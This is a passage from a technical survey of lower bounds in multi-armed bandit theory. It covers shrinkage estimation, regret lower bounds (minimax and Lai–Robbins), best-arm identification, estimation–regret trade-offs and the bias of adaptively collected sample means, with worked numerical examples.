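Its risk follows from integration by parts. For a Gaussian sample mean and a suitable function g, E[(x̄ₐ − μₐ)g] equals v times the expected derivative of g with respect to x̄ₐ. With g = x̄ₐ/S, the derivatives sum over the arms to (K − 2)/S. Expanding the squared error and substituting gives

total risk = Kv − (K − 2)²v² E(1/S)

The subtracted term is positive at every instance once K is at least 3. With ten arms, m = 100 and σ = 1:

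| Instance | Sample means | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Every mean is 0 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Every mean is 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| One mean is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Every mean is 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

As the means move away from zero, S grows and the improvement approaches zero. The worst-case risk is therefore still Kσ²/m, so both estimators are minimax.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so it is consistent with the earlier point that one arm's rewards carry no information about another arm's mean. In the third row, the squared error on the arm with mean 1 rises from 0.010 to about 0.017, but the total for the other nine arms falls by more than that. This should concern anyone who plans to use the best arm, since the arm that stands out is the one whose estimate gets worse. Zero is also an arbitrary point to shrink towards. Any other fixed point gives the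 same guarantee, with the largest gains for instances near that point.

### The value of the best arm

Sometimes the learner wants a single number, the mean of the best arm, μ* = maxₐ μₐ, without knowing which arm is best. The obvious estimate is the largest sample mean, and it is too high on average. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof: the largest sample mean is never below the sample mean of the truly best arm, which is itself correct on average. For the shop with true rates of 50% and 55% and 100 visitors per page, the higher sample rate averages about 56%. With 1,000 equally good arms, m = 100 and σ = 1, the overestimate averages 0.32. (A learner who acts on such an estimate may also choose the wrong arm, but that is a separate loss.)

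*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) reviews proofs that, for Gaussian arms, no estimator of the largest mean μ* is unbiased for all values of the means. This is because the expectation of any estimator changes smoothly as the means change, whereas the maximum of two means has a kink where they are equal.

A common remedy is to choose the arm with one part of the data and estimate its mean with the rest. On average, this underestimates the best arm's mean, because the chosen arm is sometimes not the best one. If the shop splits its data in half, it picks the worse page about 31% of the time and underestimates by about 0.015 on average, a larger bias than the 0.010 it was trying to avoid. Van Hasselt shows that this can happen however the data are split, and cites an experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Reporting the best result among several settings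 gave 41.7%, while cross-validation, which repeats the splitting and averages the results, gave 54.2%. Underestimating is still the safer mistake for someone who wants to claim that a method beats a baseline.

In a plain bandit, estimating the best arm's value μ* is as hard, in order of magnitude, as estimating all K means. To see this, compare the instance in which every mean is 0 with a random choice among the K instances in which one arm has mean d. The value of μ* is 0 in the first case and d in the second. If d = σ√(log K/m), the total variation distance between the data in the two cases is at most 1/2, because the learner doesn't know which arm to look at. (The χ² divergence, the average squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1, is (e^(md²/σ²) − 1)/K, which is below 1, and total variation is at most half its square root.) So any estimate of μ* is off by at least d/2, with probability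 at least 1/4, in at least one instance. In the running example, d/2 is 0.13. The error of the largest sample mean is at most the largest error over the arms, so it is also of order σ√(log K/m).

This can change when the learner sees features of each visitor before choosing an arm. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) studies the case where each arm's expected reward is a linear function of p such features, with its own unknown weights. Learning one arm's weights takes at least about p rewards. But when the features are Gaussian with a known covariance, about √p/ε² rewards per arm, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the best policy's value to within ε.

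This value depends on each arm's average reward, the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, but not on the vectors' directions. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, then for two different visitors shown the same arm, the product of their rewards times the inner product of their features is an unbiased estimate of the squared length of that arm's weights. A hundred visitors make 4,950 such pairs, and averaging over all the pairs reduces p to √p. Pairs of visitors shown different arms give the angles in the same way. The algorithm then simulates Gaussian rewards with the estimated means and covariances, and averages the largest reward from each draw.

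Kong and colleagues also prove that √p is close to the best possible. With equal samples from every arm, any algorithm needs about √p log K/ε² rewards per arm. Choosing arms adaptively reduces the total, about K√p/ε², by at most logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only when ε is at least √(log K)/p^(1/4), so with 10 arms and 10,000 features it covers only errors of about 0.15 or more, ignoring constants. If the covariance of the features is unknown, the saving from √p scaling shrinks, and it nearly vanishes as the required accuracy increases. The algorithm returns a value but no policy that achieves it, though the value can still help a designer decide whether the available features are worth building a policy on.

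## How is the bound proved when the learner chooses what to sample?

The bounds so far assume that someone fixed the number of rewards from each arm in advance. A shop that tests pages on live traffic rarely does this. It sends more visitors to whichever page is selling better, so the counts nₐ are random and depend on earlier rewards. It also cares about the sales it loses while it learns. Cumulative regret measures that loss over T rounds:

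regret = Σₐ Δₐ E[nₐ]

Here Δₐ, the gap of arm a, is the best arm's mean minus μₐ, and nₐ is the number of times the learner pulls arm a during the T rounds.

The earlier proofs multiplied the number of rewards by the divergence per reward, which is valid when the number is fixed and the rewards are independent. Under adaptive play, the counts depend on the rewards. For example, if the shop drops a page after a bad start, the page's low visitor count is evidence that its first few visitors didn't buy. A short proof shows that, on average, a learner still can't use this dependence to get more information from each pull than a fixed schedule would.

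### The divergence between two histories

A history is the list of arms pulled and rewards received, A₁, X₁, …, A_T, X_T. Suppose the same algorithm runs on two instances, where arm a has reward distribution Pₐ in the first and Pₐ′ in the second. The probability of a history is a product with two factors per round: the probability that the algorithm pulls that arm, given the earlier pulls and rewards, and the probability that the arm gives that reward.

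The algorithm doesn't know which instance it faces. Given the same past, it pulls each arm with the same probability in both, so the first factor cancels when we divide one history's probability by the other. The log-likelihood ratio is then a sum over rounds:

Σₜ log( P(Xₜ) / P′(Xₜ) ), with P and P′ the two distributions of the arm pulled in round t

Now take the expectation under the first instance. Whenever the algorithm pulls arm a, the reward has distribution Pₐ whatever happened before, so that round contributes KL(Pₐ‖Pₐ′) on average. Adding up the rounds gives the divergence decomposition:

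KL(history‖history′) = Σₐ E[nₐ] KL(Pₐ‖Pₐ′)

This is the fixed-count formula with expected counts, computed under the first instance only. Suppose the shop shows page 1 to its first visitor, and shows it to the second visitor only if the first one bought. If page 1 sells to 50% of visitors, an average of 1.5 visitors see it, and the divergence from the instance where it sells to 55% is 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075. If the two instances were swapped, the expected count would be 1.55.

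That asymmetry is useful in proofs. We can take an instance where the learner has good reason to neglect some arm, count how rarely it pulls that arm, and then consider a second instance where that arm is the best one. The learner can tell the two instances apart only by using its few pulls of that arm in the first instance.

### When the divergence is large

Pinsker's inequality becomes empty once the divergence reaches 2, so some bandit proofs use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead, as Ma and colleagues did for high-confidence estimation. Its most convenient form for bandits covers any event E and any two distributions P and Q:

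P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ e^(−KL(P‖Q))

The left-hand side is the sum of a test's two error probabilities. It is smallest for the test that picks whichever distribution makes the data more likely, and then it equals Σ min(p, q), where p and q are the probabilities of each possible dataset. Since min(p, q) and max(p, q) multiply to pq and together sum to 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ √(pq))² ≤ Σ min(p, q) × Σ max(p, q) ≤ 2 Σ min(p, q)

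The sum Σ √(pq) equals the expectation under P of √(q/p), which is at least e^(−KL/2) by Jensen's inequality. Squaring this bound and dividing by 2 completes the proof.

The table compares the two lower bounds on the sum of the errors with the smallest sum any test can achieve for Gaussian rewards with fixed counts.

| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | True value, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
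| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 5 | no information | 0.003 | 0.11 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber when the divergence is below about 1.6. Bretagnolle–Huber is necessary when a proof requires a very small error probability, as some of the proofs below do.

### The worst-case regret

Lattimore and Szepesvári use these two tools to prove that every algorithm has regret of at least about √(KT) on some instance. They assume Gaussian rewards with σ = 1 and fix an arbitrary algorithm.

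In instance A, arm 1 has mean D and every other arm has mean 0. We choose D at the end. The other K − 1 arms share at most T pulls, so at least one of them, arm i, gets T/(K − 1) pulls or fewer on average. Instance B is the same as A except that arm i has mean 2D, which makes it the best arm.

In A, every pull of an arm other than arm 1 costs D. If arm 1 gets at most half of the pulls, the learner loses at least TD/2. In B, every pull of arm 1 costs D, so if arm 1 gets more than half of the pulls, the learner again loses at least TD/2. Whatever the learner does with arm 1, it does badly in one of the two instances unless it can tell them apart. Bretagnolle–Huber gives

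regret in A + regret in B ≥ (TD/2) × [ P_A(n₁ ≤ T/2) + P_B(n₁ > T/2) ] ≥ (TD/4) e^(−KL)

The instances differ only in arm i, whose mean moves by 2D, so by the divergence decomposition

KL = E_A[nᵢ] × (2D)²/2 ≤ 2TD²/(K − 1)

A large D makes mistakes expensive but easy to avoid. The best compromise is D = ½√((K − 1)/T), at which the divergence is at most ½. The two regrets then sum to at least 0.0758√((K − 1)T), and the larger of them is at least half of that. Rounding the constant down, for T ≥ K − 1,

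worst-case regret ≥ √((K − 1)T)/27

For other noise levels, multiply D and the bound by σ.

With K = 11 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, D is 0.0158. In instance A, the learner pulls some arm at most 1,000 times on average, and instance B raises that arm's mean from 0 to 0.0316. The average of 1,000 rewards also has a standard error of 0.0316, so the learner could easily miss the change. The bound is √100,000/27, or about 11.7.

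In the proof, the choice of arm i depends on how the algorithm behaves in A. If arm i were fixed beforehand, a learner could use half its pulls on that arm, the divergence could be of order TD², and the factor √(K − 1) would disappear. This is the main difference from the two-point method for fixed data, where the pair of instances doesn't depend on the estimator.

The constant is poor, and it's easy to do better. An older argument, which goes back to Auer and colleagues in the 1990s, starts from the instance where every mean is 0 and considers K alternatives, each raising a different arm to D. Let n̄ᵢ be the expected pulls of arm i in the starting instance. By Pinsker's inequality, raising arm i to D can increase its expected pulls by at most (TD/2)√n̄ᵢ. The n̄ᵢ sum to T, so on average over the K alternatives, the raised arm gets at most

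T/K + (TD/2)√(T/K)

pulls. Every other pull costs D. With D = (1 − 1/K)√(K/T), the average regret over the alternatives is at least ½(1 − 1/K)²√(KT). For 11 arms and 10,000 rounds this is about 137, nearly twelve times the previous figure. The most that a learner could lose in these instances, by never pulling the good arm, is about 301. So in the worst case a learner must lose close to half of what there is to lose.

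The √(KT) lower bound is tight up to a constant factor, because some algorithms attain that rate. One is MOSS, which Audibert and Bubeck published in 2009. In each round, it adds a bonus to each arm's sample mean and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus for arm a is proportional to √(log(T/(Knₐ))/nₐ), where nₐ is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and it drops to zero once the arm has been pulled T/K times, an even share of the rounds.

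The better-known UCB algorithm pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Chen and colleagues sort the arms by gap to prove that its regret is of order √(KT log T). An arm with gap Δₐ gets about log T/Δₐ² pulls before its upper confidence bound falls too low, so it adds about log T/Δₐ to the regret. Arms with gaps above some threshold D therefore add at most about K log T/D in total, while arms below the threshold add at most D per round. Choosing D to balance K log T/D against TD gives the bound. At T = 10,000, √(log T) is about 3, so the increase over the best rate is modest.

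The two instances in the first proof also limit the quality of the arm the learner recommends after T rounds. The recommended arm's expected reward is D below the best arm's if the learner recommends any arm other than arm 1 in instance A, or arm 1 in instance B. By the same calculation, the worst-case expected suboptimality is at least 0.0758√((K − 1)/T), which is 0.0024 in the example. This bound holds even for a learner that uses every pull to gather information, without trying to limit its losses during the experiment.

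Average regret can be low even if the learner occasionally does very badly, so some recent work bounds the regret that a learner exceeds with probability δ. For Gaussian bandits, this regret grows like √(KT log(1/δ)) in the worst case. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) proves bounds of this kind for a much wider class of problems and recovers the optimal rate for two Gaussian arms as a special case.

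### A bound for each instance

The worst-case bound concerns instances whose gaps are chosen according to T, but a shop whose pages differ by 5 percentage points may want to know the least regret it can have on its own instance. If any algorithm is allowed, the answer is zero, because "always show page 2" has no regret when page 2 is better. In 1985, Lai and Robbins therefore considered only consistent algorithms, whose regret on every instance eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This excludes "always show page 2", because its regret grows in proportion to T when page 1 is better.

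Take an arm a with gap Δₐ, and build a second instance by raising that arm's mean to slightly above the best, by an amount η. If the learner pulls arm a more than T/2 times in the original instance, it loses at least TΔₐ/2. If it pulls arm a at most T/2 times in the altered instance, it loses at least Tη/2. Therefore

regret + regret′ ≥ (T/4) × min(Δₐ, η) × e^(−E[nₐ] KL)

For a consistent algorithm, the left-hand side is eventually below T^α for any α > 0, however small. The exponential must then be below a constant times T^(α − 1), and taking logarithms gives

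E[nₐ] × KL ≥ (1 − α) log T − constant

As α and η shrink to zero, the learner has to pull arm a at least about log T/KL times, where KL is the divergence from arm a's distribution to the best arm's. For Gaussian rewards this is (2σ²/Δₐ²) log T pulls, so the total regret grows at least as fast as

Σₐ (2σ²/Δₐ) log T

with the sum over the arms that aren't the best. The divergence between the two histories is itself about log T here, or 9.2 at T = 10,000, so Pinsker's inequality would prove nothing.

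For the shop, the divergence from page 1 to page 2 is 0.005 per visitor, so log T/KL is about 199 log T. In the long run, every tenfold increase in traffic means showing the worse page to about 458 more visitors and losing about 23 sales. A learner that stopped checking page 1 would lose nothing on this instance, but it would fail on the instance where page 1 is better but had poor early results.

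Several algorithms match this bound, including its constant. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) lists KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose confidence bounds use the KL divergence, and Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data. Thompson proposed the latter method in 1933, about eighty years before it was proved optimal.

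The two bounds are consistent, even though log T is far smaller than √T for large T, because the logarithmic bound has Δₐ in the denominator. With a gap of around √(log T/T), the expression (2σ²/Δₐ) log T is of order √(T log T), and at smaller gaps it exceeds TΔₐ, the most regret that pulling that arm could cause. The logarithmic bound applies only when T is large compared with 1/Δₐ².

The bound also doesn't restrict what an algorithm does at any practical T. A consistent algorithm could pull arm 1 for its first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds and only then start learning. A finite-time version of the theorem, which applies at actual sample sizes, rules this out by replacing consistency with a cap on the regret in nearby instances. If an algorithm's regret never exceeds C√T when any one arm's mean is raised by up to twice its gap, then its regret on the original instance is at least about half the Lai–Robbins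 value, minus a term that depends on C and the gaps.

### Finding a good arm with high confidence

A drug company choosing which compound to take forward wants to know how many patients it must test to be reasonably sure of its choice. In the bandit version of this problem, the learner chooses which arm to pull, when to stop, and which arm to recommend. On every instance, it must recommend an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The goal is to minimize the expected number of pulls.

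Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that on some instance this takes at least a constant times

(K/ε²) log(1/δ)

pulls. An earlier bound by Even-Dar and colleagues had covered only failure probabilities above 1/K, which left out the high-confidence case. The hard instance for yes-or-no rewards has one arm with mean ½ + ε and all the others at ½. For each of the others there is an alternative in which its mean is ½ + 2ε, and there the learner must recommend it.

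To prove the bound, Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare the likelihoods of individual histories. Suppose that in the first instance the learner pulls one of the ordinary arms too rarely. Then, with probability above ¼, the learner recommends the correct arm after a history that is at least 4δ times as likely in the alternative as in the first instance. So in the alternative, where that arm is the wrong answer, the learner still recommends it with probability above δ. The proof has to control the number of pulls and the running total of rewards separately, and each step makes the constant in the bound smaller. With 11 arms, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 55 pulls, or about five per arm.

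Nobody could find a 5-point difference with five pulls per arm, so that figure is far too low. Kaufmann and colleagues get a much better one from a single inequality. It starts from the divergence decomposition, which remains true when the learner decides when to stop, as long as that decision depends only on what it has already seen. Discard the whole history except for whether some event E happened. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence can only fall, so

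Σₐ E[nₐ] KL(Pₐ‖Pₐ′) ≥ d( P(E), P′(E) )

where d(x, y) stands for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. The literature knows this as the transportation inequality. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality for bandits follows from it, but advise against taking that step, because the interesting events have probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

Let E be the event that the learner recommends the arm at ½ + ε. Its probability is at least 1 − δ in the first instance and at most δ in the alternative, so d is at least log(1/(2.4δ)). Only one arm differs between the instances, so the learner must pull that arm at least log(1/(2.4δ))/KL times on average. In the example, the arm's mean moves from 0.50 to 0.60, a divergence of 0.0204 per pull, so the bound is 296 pulls. The same bound applies to each of the ten ordinary arms, so the total is at least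 2,955 pulls, over fifty times the earlier figure for the same instances.

The transportation inequality also allows alternatives that change several arms at once. Return to the shop's two pages, and treat the rewards as Gaussian with σ = 0.5. To make the worse page the better one, we could raise it by the full gap Δ and leave the other alone. Or we could move both pages to the midpoint and let them just cross. Each mean then moves by only Δ/2, and every visitor, to either page, contributes Δ²/(8σ²) to the divergence. The total number of visitors must therefore be at least

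(8σ²/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ))

on average. With Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 visitors. Changing one page at a time gives only half as many. No way of splitting the traffic gets round the limit, since visitors to both pages are equally informative about this alternative. A stopping rule that Herbert Robbins proposed in 1970 matches it as δ goes to zero, and that rule simply shows the two pages equally often.

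Equal splitting is no longer optimal when the arms have different noise levels. The bound then has (σ₁ + σ₂)² in place of 4σ², and a learner can attain it for small δ by pulling each arm in proportion to its standard deviation. For σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 3, equal splitting needs 25% more pulls than this. Equal counts raised the sum of variances by the same 25% under a fixed budget, because the variance of the difference between two sample means is the sum of their variances.

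With more than two arms, the best alternative depends on how the learner divides its pulls. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) therefore combines several alternatives in one bound, which holds at any δ and for any instance with a single best arm. The bound has the form of a game in which the learner chooses what share of its pulls each arm gets, and an adversary then chooses the alternative that those shares make hardest to detect. The solution gives the smallest possible number of pulls and the shares a learner should aim for.

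Adaptive sampling removes a factor of log K from the number of samples a fixed schedule needs to find a near-best arm. With equal counts, picking out one good arm among K takes of order log K rewards from each arm, by the Fano argument. The median elimination algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues needs a constant times (K/ε²) log(1/δ) in total, which matches the lower bound. It works in stages, and after each stage it drops the half of the arms with the lower sample means. The number of arms falls quickly enough that the learner can pull each remaining arm more times at every stage and still stay within that total. With 1,000 arms, log K is about 7, so the saving is much smaller than the factor of K that remains. The learner gets this saving by leaving most arms' means poorly estimated.

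### One method for all of these bounds

The proofs above have a lot in common, but the classical methods don't cover them. Fano's and Assouad's methods fix a set of instances without reference to the algorithm, and require any two of them to be so far apart that no single answer is good for both. The regret proof instead chooses its second instance based on what the algorithm rarely samples. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* gives a general theorem that covers both the three methods for fixed data and these adaptive proofs. The theorem replaces the requirement about distances with one that involves the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is run on data from a reference distribution, and its answer would rarely be good for an instance drawn at random. If the real data differ little from the reference data, then the algorithm must often fail on the real data too.

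The theorem was needed because an earlier general theory gave lower bounds that were too weak for structured problems. Foster and colleagues had introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to explore, or roughly how much reward a learner must give up to tell its current best guess from the alternatives. Lower bounds based on it generalise the two-point method and, like that method, miss the extra rounds needed to estimate many quantities at once. Suppose each arm's mean is a linear function of p known features. Finding an arm within ε of the best takes about p²/ε² rounds, but the coefficient yields a lower bound of only p/ε². The missing factor of p comes from having to estimate p weights, and the proof recovers it by comparing many instances instead of two.

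*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* also characterizes which bandit problems a learner can solve in finite time, allowing infinitely many arms and any kind of structure linking them. A problem is learnable exactly when its fractional covering number is finite at every accuracy. Informally, this is the number of blind guesses a learner would need to hit a near-optimal arm, whatever the instance. For K unrelated arms with one good one, it is K. The fractional covering number gives much less information about how many rounds learning takes, because the upper and lower bounds can differ exponentially.

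The rates for K unrelated arms are mostly settled. Most of the recent progress is in reinforcement learning, where a choice also affects which options come next. Chen and colleagues consider a learner that plays M episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and K actions. The worst-case regret is of order √(SKH³M), up to logarithmic factors. With one state and one step per episode, this reduces to the bandit rate, √(KM). The UCB-VI algorithm attains the general rate by adding confidence bonuses to its estimates of long-run reward, much as UCB does for arms. But its guarantee becomes optimal only after about S³KH³ episodes, which is 80 billion for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps.

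Later algorithms have removed most of this delay. Chen and colleagues report that methods that first estimate how the environment works and then plan using that estimate can now reach the optimal rate even when data are scarce. Methods that learn the value of each action directly need less memory, but standard versions of Q-learning, the best known of them, fall short of the optimal rate in some regimes. No one yet knows whether any such method can match the lower bound in every regime and still save memory.

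## Can a learner earn well and still learn every arm's value?

A learner with low cumulative regret rarely pulls bad arms, so it learns little about them. Suppose two arms have noise with standard deviation σ = 1, and the learner pulls the worse arm 100 times in a million rounds. The standard error of an arm's sample mean depends on how many times the learner pulled that arm, not on the total number of rounds. It is about 1/√100 = 0.1 for the worse arm and about 0.001 for the better one.

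The Lai–Robbins bound requires about 100 pulls here if the gap is 0.53. In general, a learner that just meets the bound pulls an arm with gap D about (2σ²/D²) log T times, so its estimate of that arm's mean has a standard error of about D/√(2 log T). After a million rounds this is 19% of the gap, whatever the gap and the noise level. Halving that percentage would take 10²⁴ rounds.

A shop that will only use its better page may not care about each page's exact value. But the sponsor of a clinical trial may want to know how much better the best drug is, and other researchers may want estimates for the other treatments.

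### The price of an accurate estimate

With two arms, the regret R is D × E[n₂], where D is the gap between the arms' expected rewards and n₂ is the number of pulls of the worse arm. The error in that arm's estimated mean is about σ/√n₂, where σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Substituting R/D for n₂ gives an error of about σ√(D/R), so the error times √R is about σ√D, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

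To prove that no estimator can beat this rate, we can combine the two-mean argument with the divergence decomposition. Take any instance and build an alternative by lowering the worse arm's mean by 2h. The divergence between the two histories is 2h²E[n₂]/σ², with the expected count taken in the original instance. If h = σ/(2√E[n₂]), the expected absolute error is at least σ/(8√E[n₂]) in one of the two instances. Therefore

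largest error over all instances ≥ (σ/8) √(D/R)

Here D and R belong to the original instance, but the large error might occur in the alternative, so the inequality may relate the regret in one instance to the error in another. However, it holds whichever instance we start from, so we can start from the one with the largest error. In that instance, the error times √R is at least (σ/8)√D.

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, study this conflict for treatment effects, meaning differences between arms' means. They call an experiment Pareto optimal if no other experiment has lower regret without a larger error, or a smaller error without higher regret. For gaps of constant size, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that an experiment is Pareto optimal exactly when its error times the square root of its regret stays bounded on every instance.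 The proof in their *Online Appendix for "Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design"* follows the argument above for rewards of −1 and 1, with a constant of about 0.077 in place of 1/8.

Their algorithm attains the bound by continuing to pull the worse arm after it has identified the better one. It does so in round t with probability 1/(2t^α), where the experimenter chooses α between 0 and 1. It makes about T^(1−α) of these extra pulls, so the regret grows at that rate and the error shrinks like T^(−(1−α)/2). The table covers a million rounds with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.5, and counts only the extra pulls, as if they began in round 1.

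| α | Extra pulls of the worse arm | Regret from them | Standard error from that many pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 0.0014 |
| 0.25 | 21,100 | 10,500 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 62 | 31 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.37 |

In every row, the standard error times the square root of the regret is about 0.71, which is √0.5. Reducing the standard error to a tenth therefore multiplies the regret by a hundred.

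With K arms, the same regret is divided among pulls of K − 1 bad arms, so at least one of them gets only about R/K pulls and its error is of order √(K/R). *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) proves this version without assuming gaps of constant size. The paper mainly studies experiments in which one person's treatment affects other people, but the ordinary bandit is a special case. Its algorithm pulls all the arms equally often for an initial period, estimates their values from that period alone, and then switches to UCB. With 10 arms and a million rounds, an initial period of √(KT), or about 3,160 rounds, gives every arm about 316 pulls and a standard error of 0.056. The regret from this period is at most of order √(KT), the same order as the unavoidable worst-case regret. A learner that only needs the best worst-case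 rate can therefore also get rough estimates of every arm's value.

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a set of m items out of d in each round. A video platform, for example, might switch on several features at once and see only the total watch time. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality still requires error times √regret to stay bounded, up to logarithms. If the platform also sees a separate reward for each feature, the paper's upper bound on this product for comparing whole sets improves by a factor of about √(d/m). The gain comes from better estimates, since the regret guarantee is of the same order either way. The paper's lower bound is a constant proved for two items, so it does not show how the best possible product depends on d and m.

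### Estimating rewards by watching a learner

Sometimes an analyst can see which arms a learner chose but not the rewards it received. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring rewards from observed behaviour. If the person or program being watched, called the demonstrator, already knows the best arm, its choices show which arm that is but not how much worse the others are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) instead study a demonstrator that is still learning.

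They prove that for yes-or-no rewards with means between ¼ and ¾, and for any arm a other than the best, there is an alternative instance such that the observer's expected error in one of the two is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√E[nₐ], 1)

The observer may know the demonstrator's algorithm and the best arm's mean, but not which arm has it. In the proof, the observer also sees the rewards, which can only help, and the usual limit on telling two instances apart then applies. For two arms, the error is again at least of order √(D/R), where R is now the demonstrator's regret.

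An observer who never sees a reward can nearly match this bound if the demonstrator uses a suitable algorithm. One such algorithm is successive elimination, which pulls all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm when its sample mean falls two confidence widths below the highest one. The gap between the two sample means must be close to two widths when the arm is dropped, so an observer who knows the formula for the width can estimate the gap from the number of pulls. With T = 1,000,000 and a width of √(2 log T/n), an arm dropped after 1,000 pulls has a width of 0.166, so its estimated gap is 0.33. Guo and colleagues give a similar method for UCB and show that in both cases the error is within a logarithmic factor of 1/√E[nₐ]. In their two-arm simulations, the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the demonstrator's regret, consistent with the theory.

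The method needs a demonstrator whose behaviour depends on the sizes of the gaps. A demonstrator that pulls arms at random for the first T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the one with the highest sample mean has sublinear regret, but its choices show only which arm won. The observer also needs to know the constants in the confidence widths. Without them, Guo and colleagues can recover the gaps only up to a common factor, which is still enough to tell that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another.

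### Earning well and choosing well

A learner might not need every arm's value if it only has to recommend a good arm at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing face cream formulas mostly cares about the one it will eventually sell, so it should minimise simple regret, the suboptimality of its final choice.

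Low cumulative regret guarantees a reasonably good final choice. If the learner recommends each arm with probability nₐ/T, the expected suboptimality equals R/T. When R is of order √(KT), this is of order √(K/T), the best possible worst-case rate.

The conflict appears when we fix an instance and let T grow. With equal sampling, the expected suboptimality falls exponentially in T. For a low-regret learner it falls much more slowly. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of at most a constant times ε(T) on every instance, where ε(T) might be log T. Bubeck and colleagues show that for any three or more yes-or-no arms with different means, none of them equal to 1, there is an ordering of the arms for which

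expected suboptimality ≥ (D/2) e^(−c ε(T))

where D is the smallest gap and c depends on the instance. The statement has to allow reordering because a rule that always recommends arm 3 is perfect when arm 3 happens to be best. For UCB, ε(T) is log T, so the lower bound is a power of 1/T.

An unlucky start causes the problem. To keep its regret logarithmic, a learner has to stop pulling an arm that returns only zeros after some b log T pulls. An arm that gives a reward half the time produces that many zeros in a row with probability 2^(−b log T), which equals T^(−0.69b). When this happens to the best arm, the learner stops pulling it and has no data to distinguish it from a worthless one.

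As a rough example, suppose two Gaussian arms have σ = 1 and means 0.5 apart, and a learner has 1,000 rounds. If the learner pulls each arm 500 times, the sample means are in the wrong order about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The Lai–Robbins bound suggests about 55 pulls of the worse arm. Even if the learner fixed the counts at 55 and 945 in advance, the order would be wrong about once in 6,400 attempts.

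This result holds for large T. Bubeck and colleagues also found that some low-regret methods recommend better arms than equal sampling does when T is small or moderate. A compromise can also add little regret. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, study an experimenter who can stop at any point and give one treatment to everyone left. In a simulation with six arms and a population of 100 million, they modified Thompson sampling to pull close rivals of the leading arm more often. This made the experiment much shorter and had very little effect on total regret over the whole population. Their theory assumes that the population is large and that the differences between treatments are not nearly undetectable.

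### Why adaptive sample means are biased

With fixed counts, a sample mean is right on average. Under adaptive play it usually isn't. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, illustrate this with three pulls of two yes-or-no arms. The learner pulls each arm once and then pulls the one with the higher reward, choosing arm 1 if they tie. Suppose both arms have mean 0.5. These are the possible outcomes for arm 1:

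| First rewards | Probability | Pulls of arm 1 | Average sample mean of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both pay 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Arm 1 pays 0, arm 2 pays 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Arm 1's sample mean averages 0.4375, which is too low by 1/16. When arm 1's first reward is high, a second pull brings its sample mean back towards 0.5 on average. When its first reward is low and arm 2's is high, arm 1 is not pulled again, so its sample mean stays low. Arm 2's sample mean is also too low by 1/16 on average.

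Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias that holds for any sampling rule, even if the learner decides when to stop. Each pull of arm a pays μₐ on average whatever came before, so the expected total reward from the arm is μₐE[nₐ]. This total is also the sample mean times the count. Writing the expectation of that product as the product of the expectations plus a covariance gives

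E[x̄ₐ] − μₐ = −Cov(x̄ₐ, nₐ) / E[nₐ]

If higher rewards lead to more pulls, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is negative for a given arm after a fixed number of rounds under greedy sampling, UCB-type rules and Thompson sampling.

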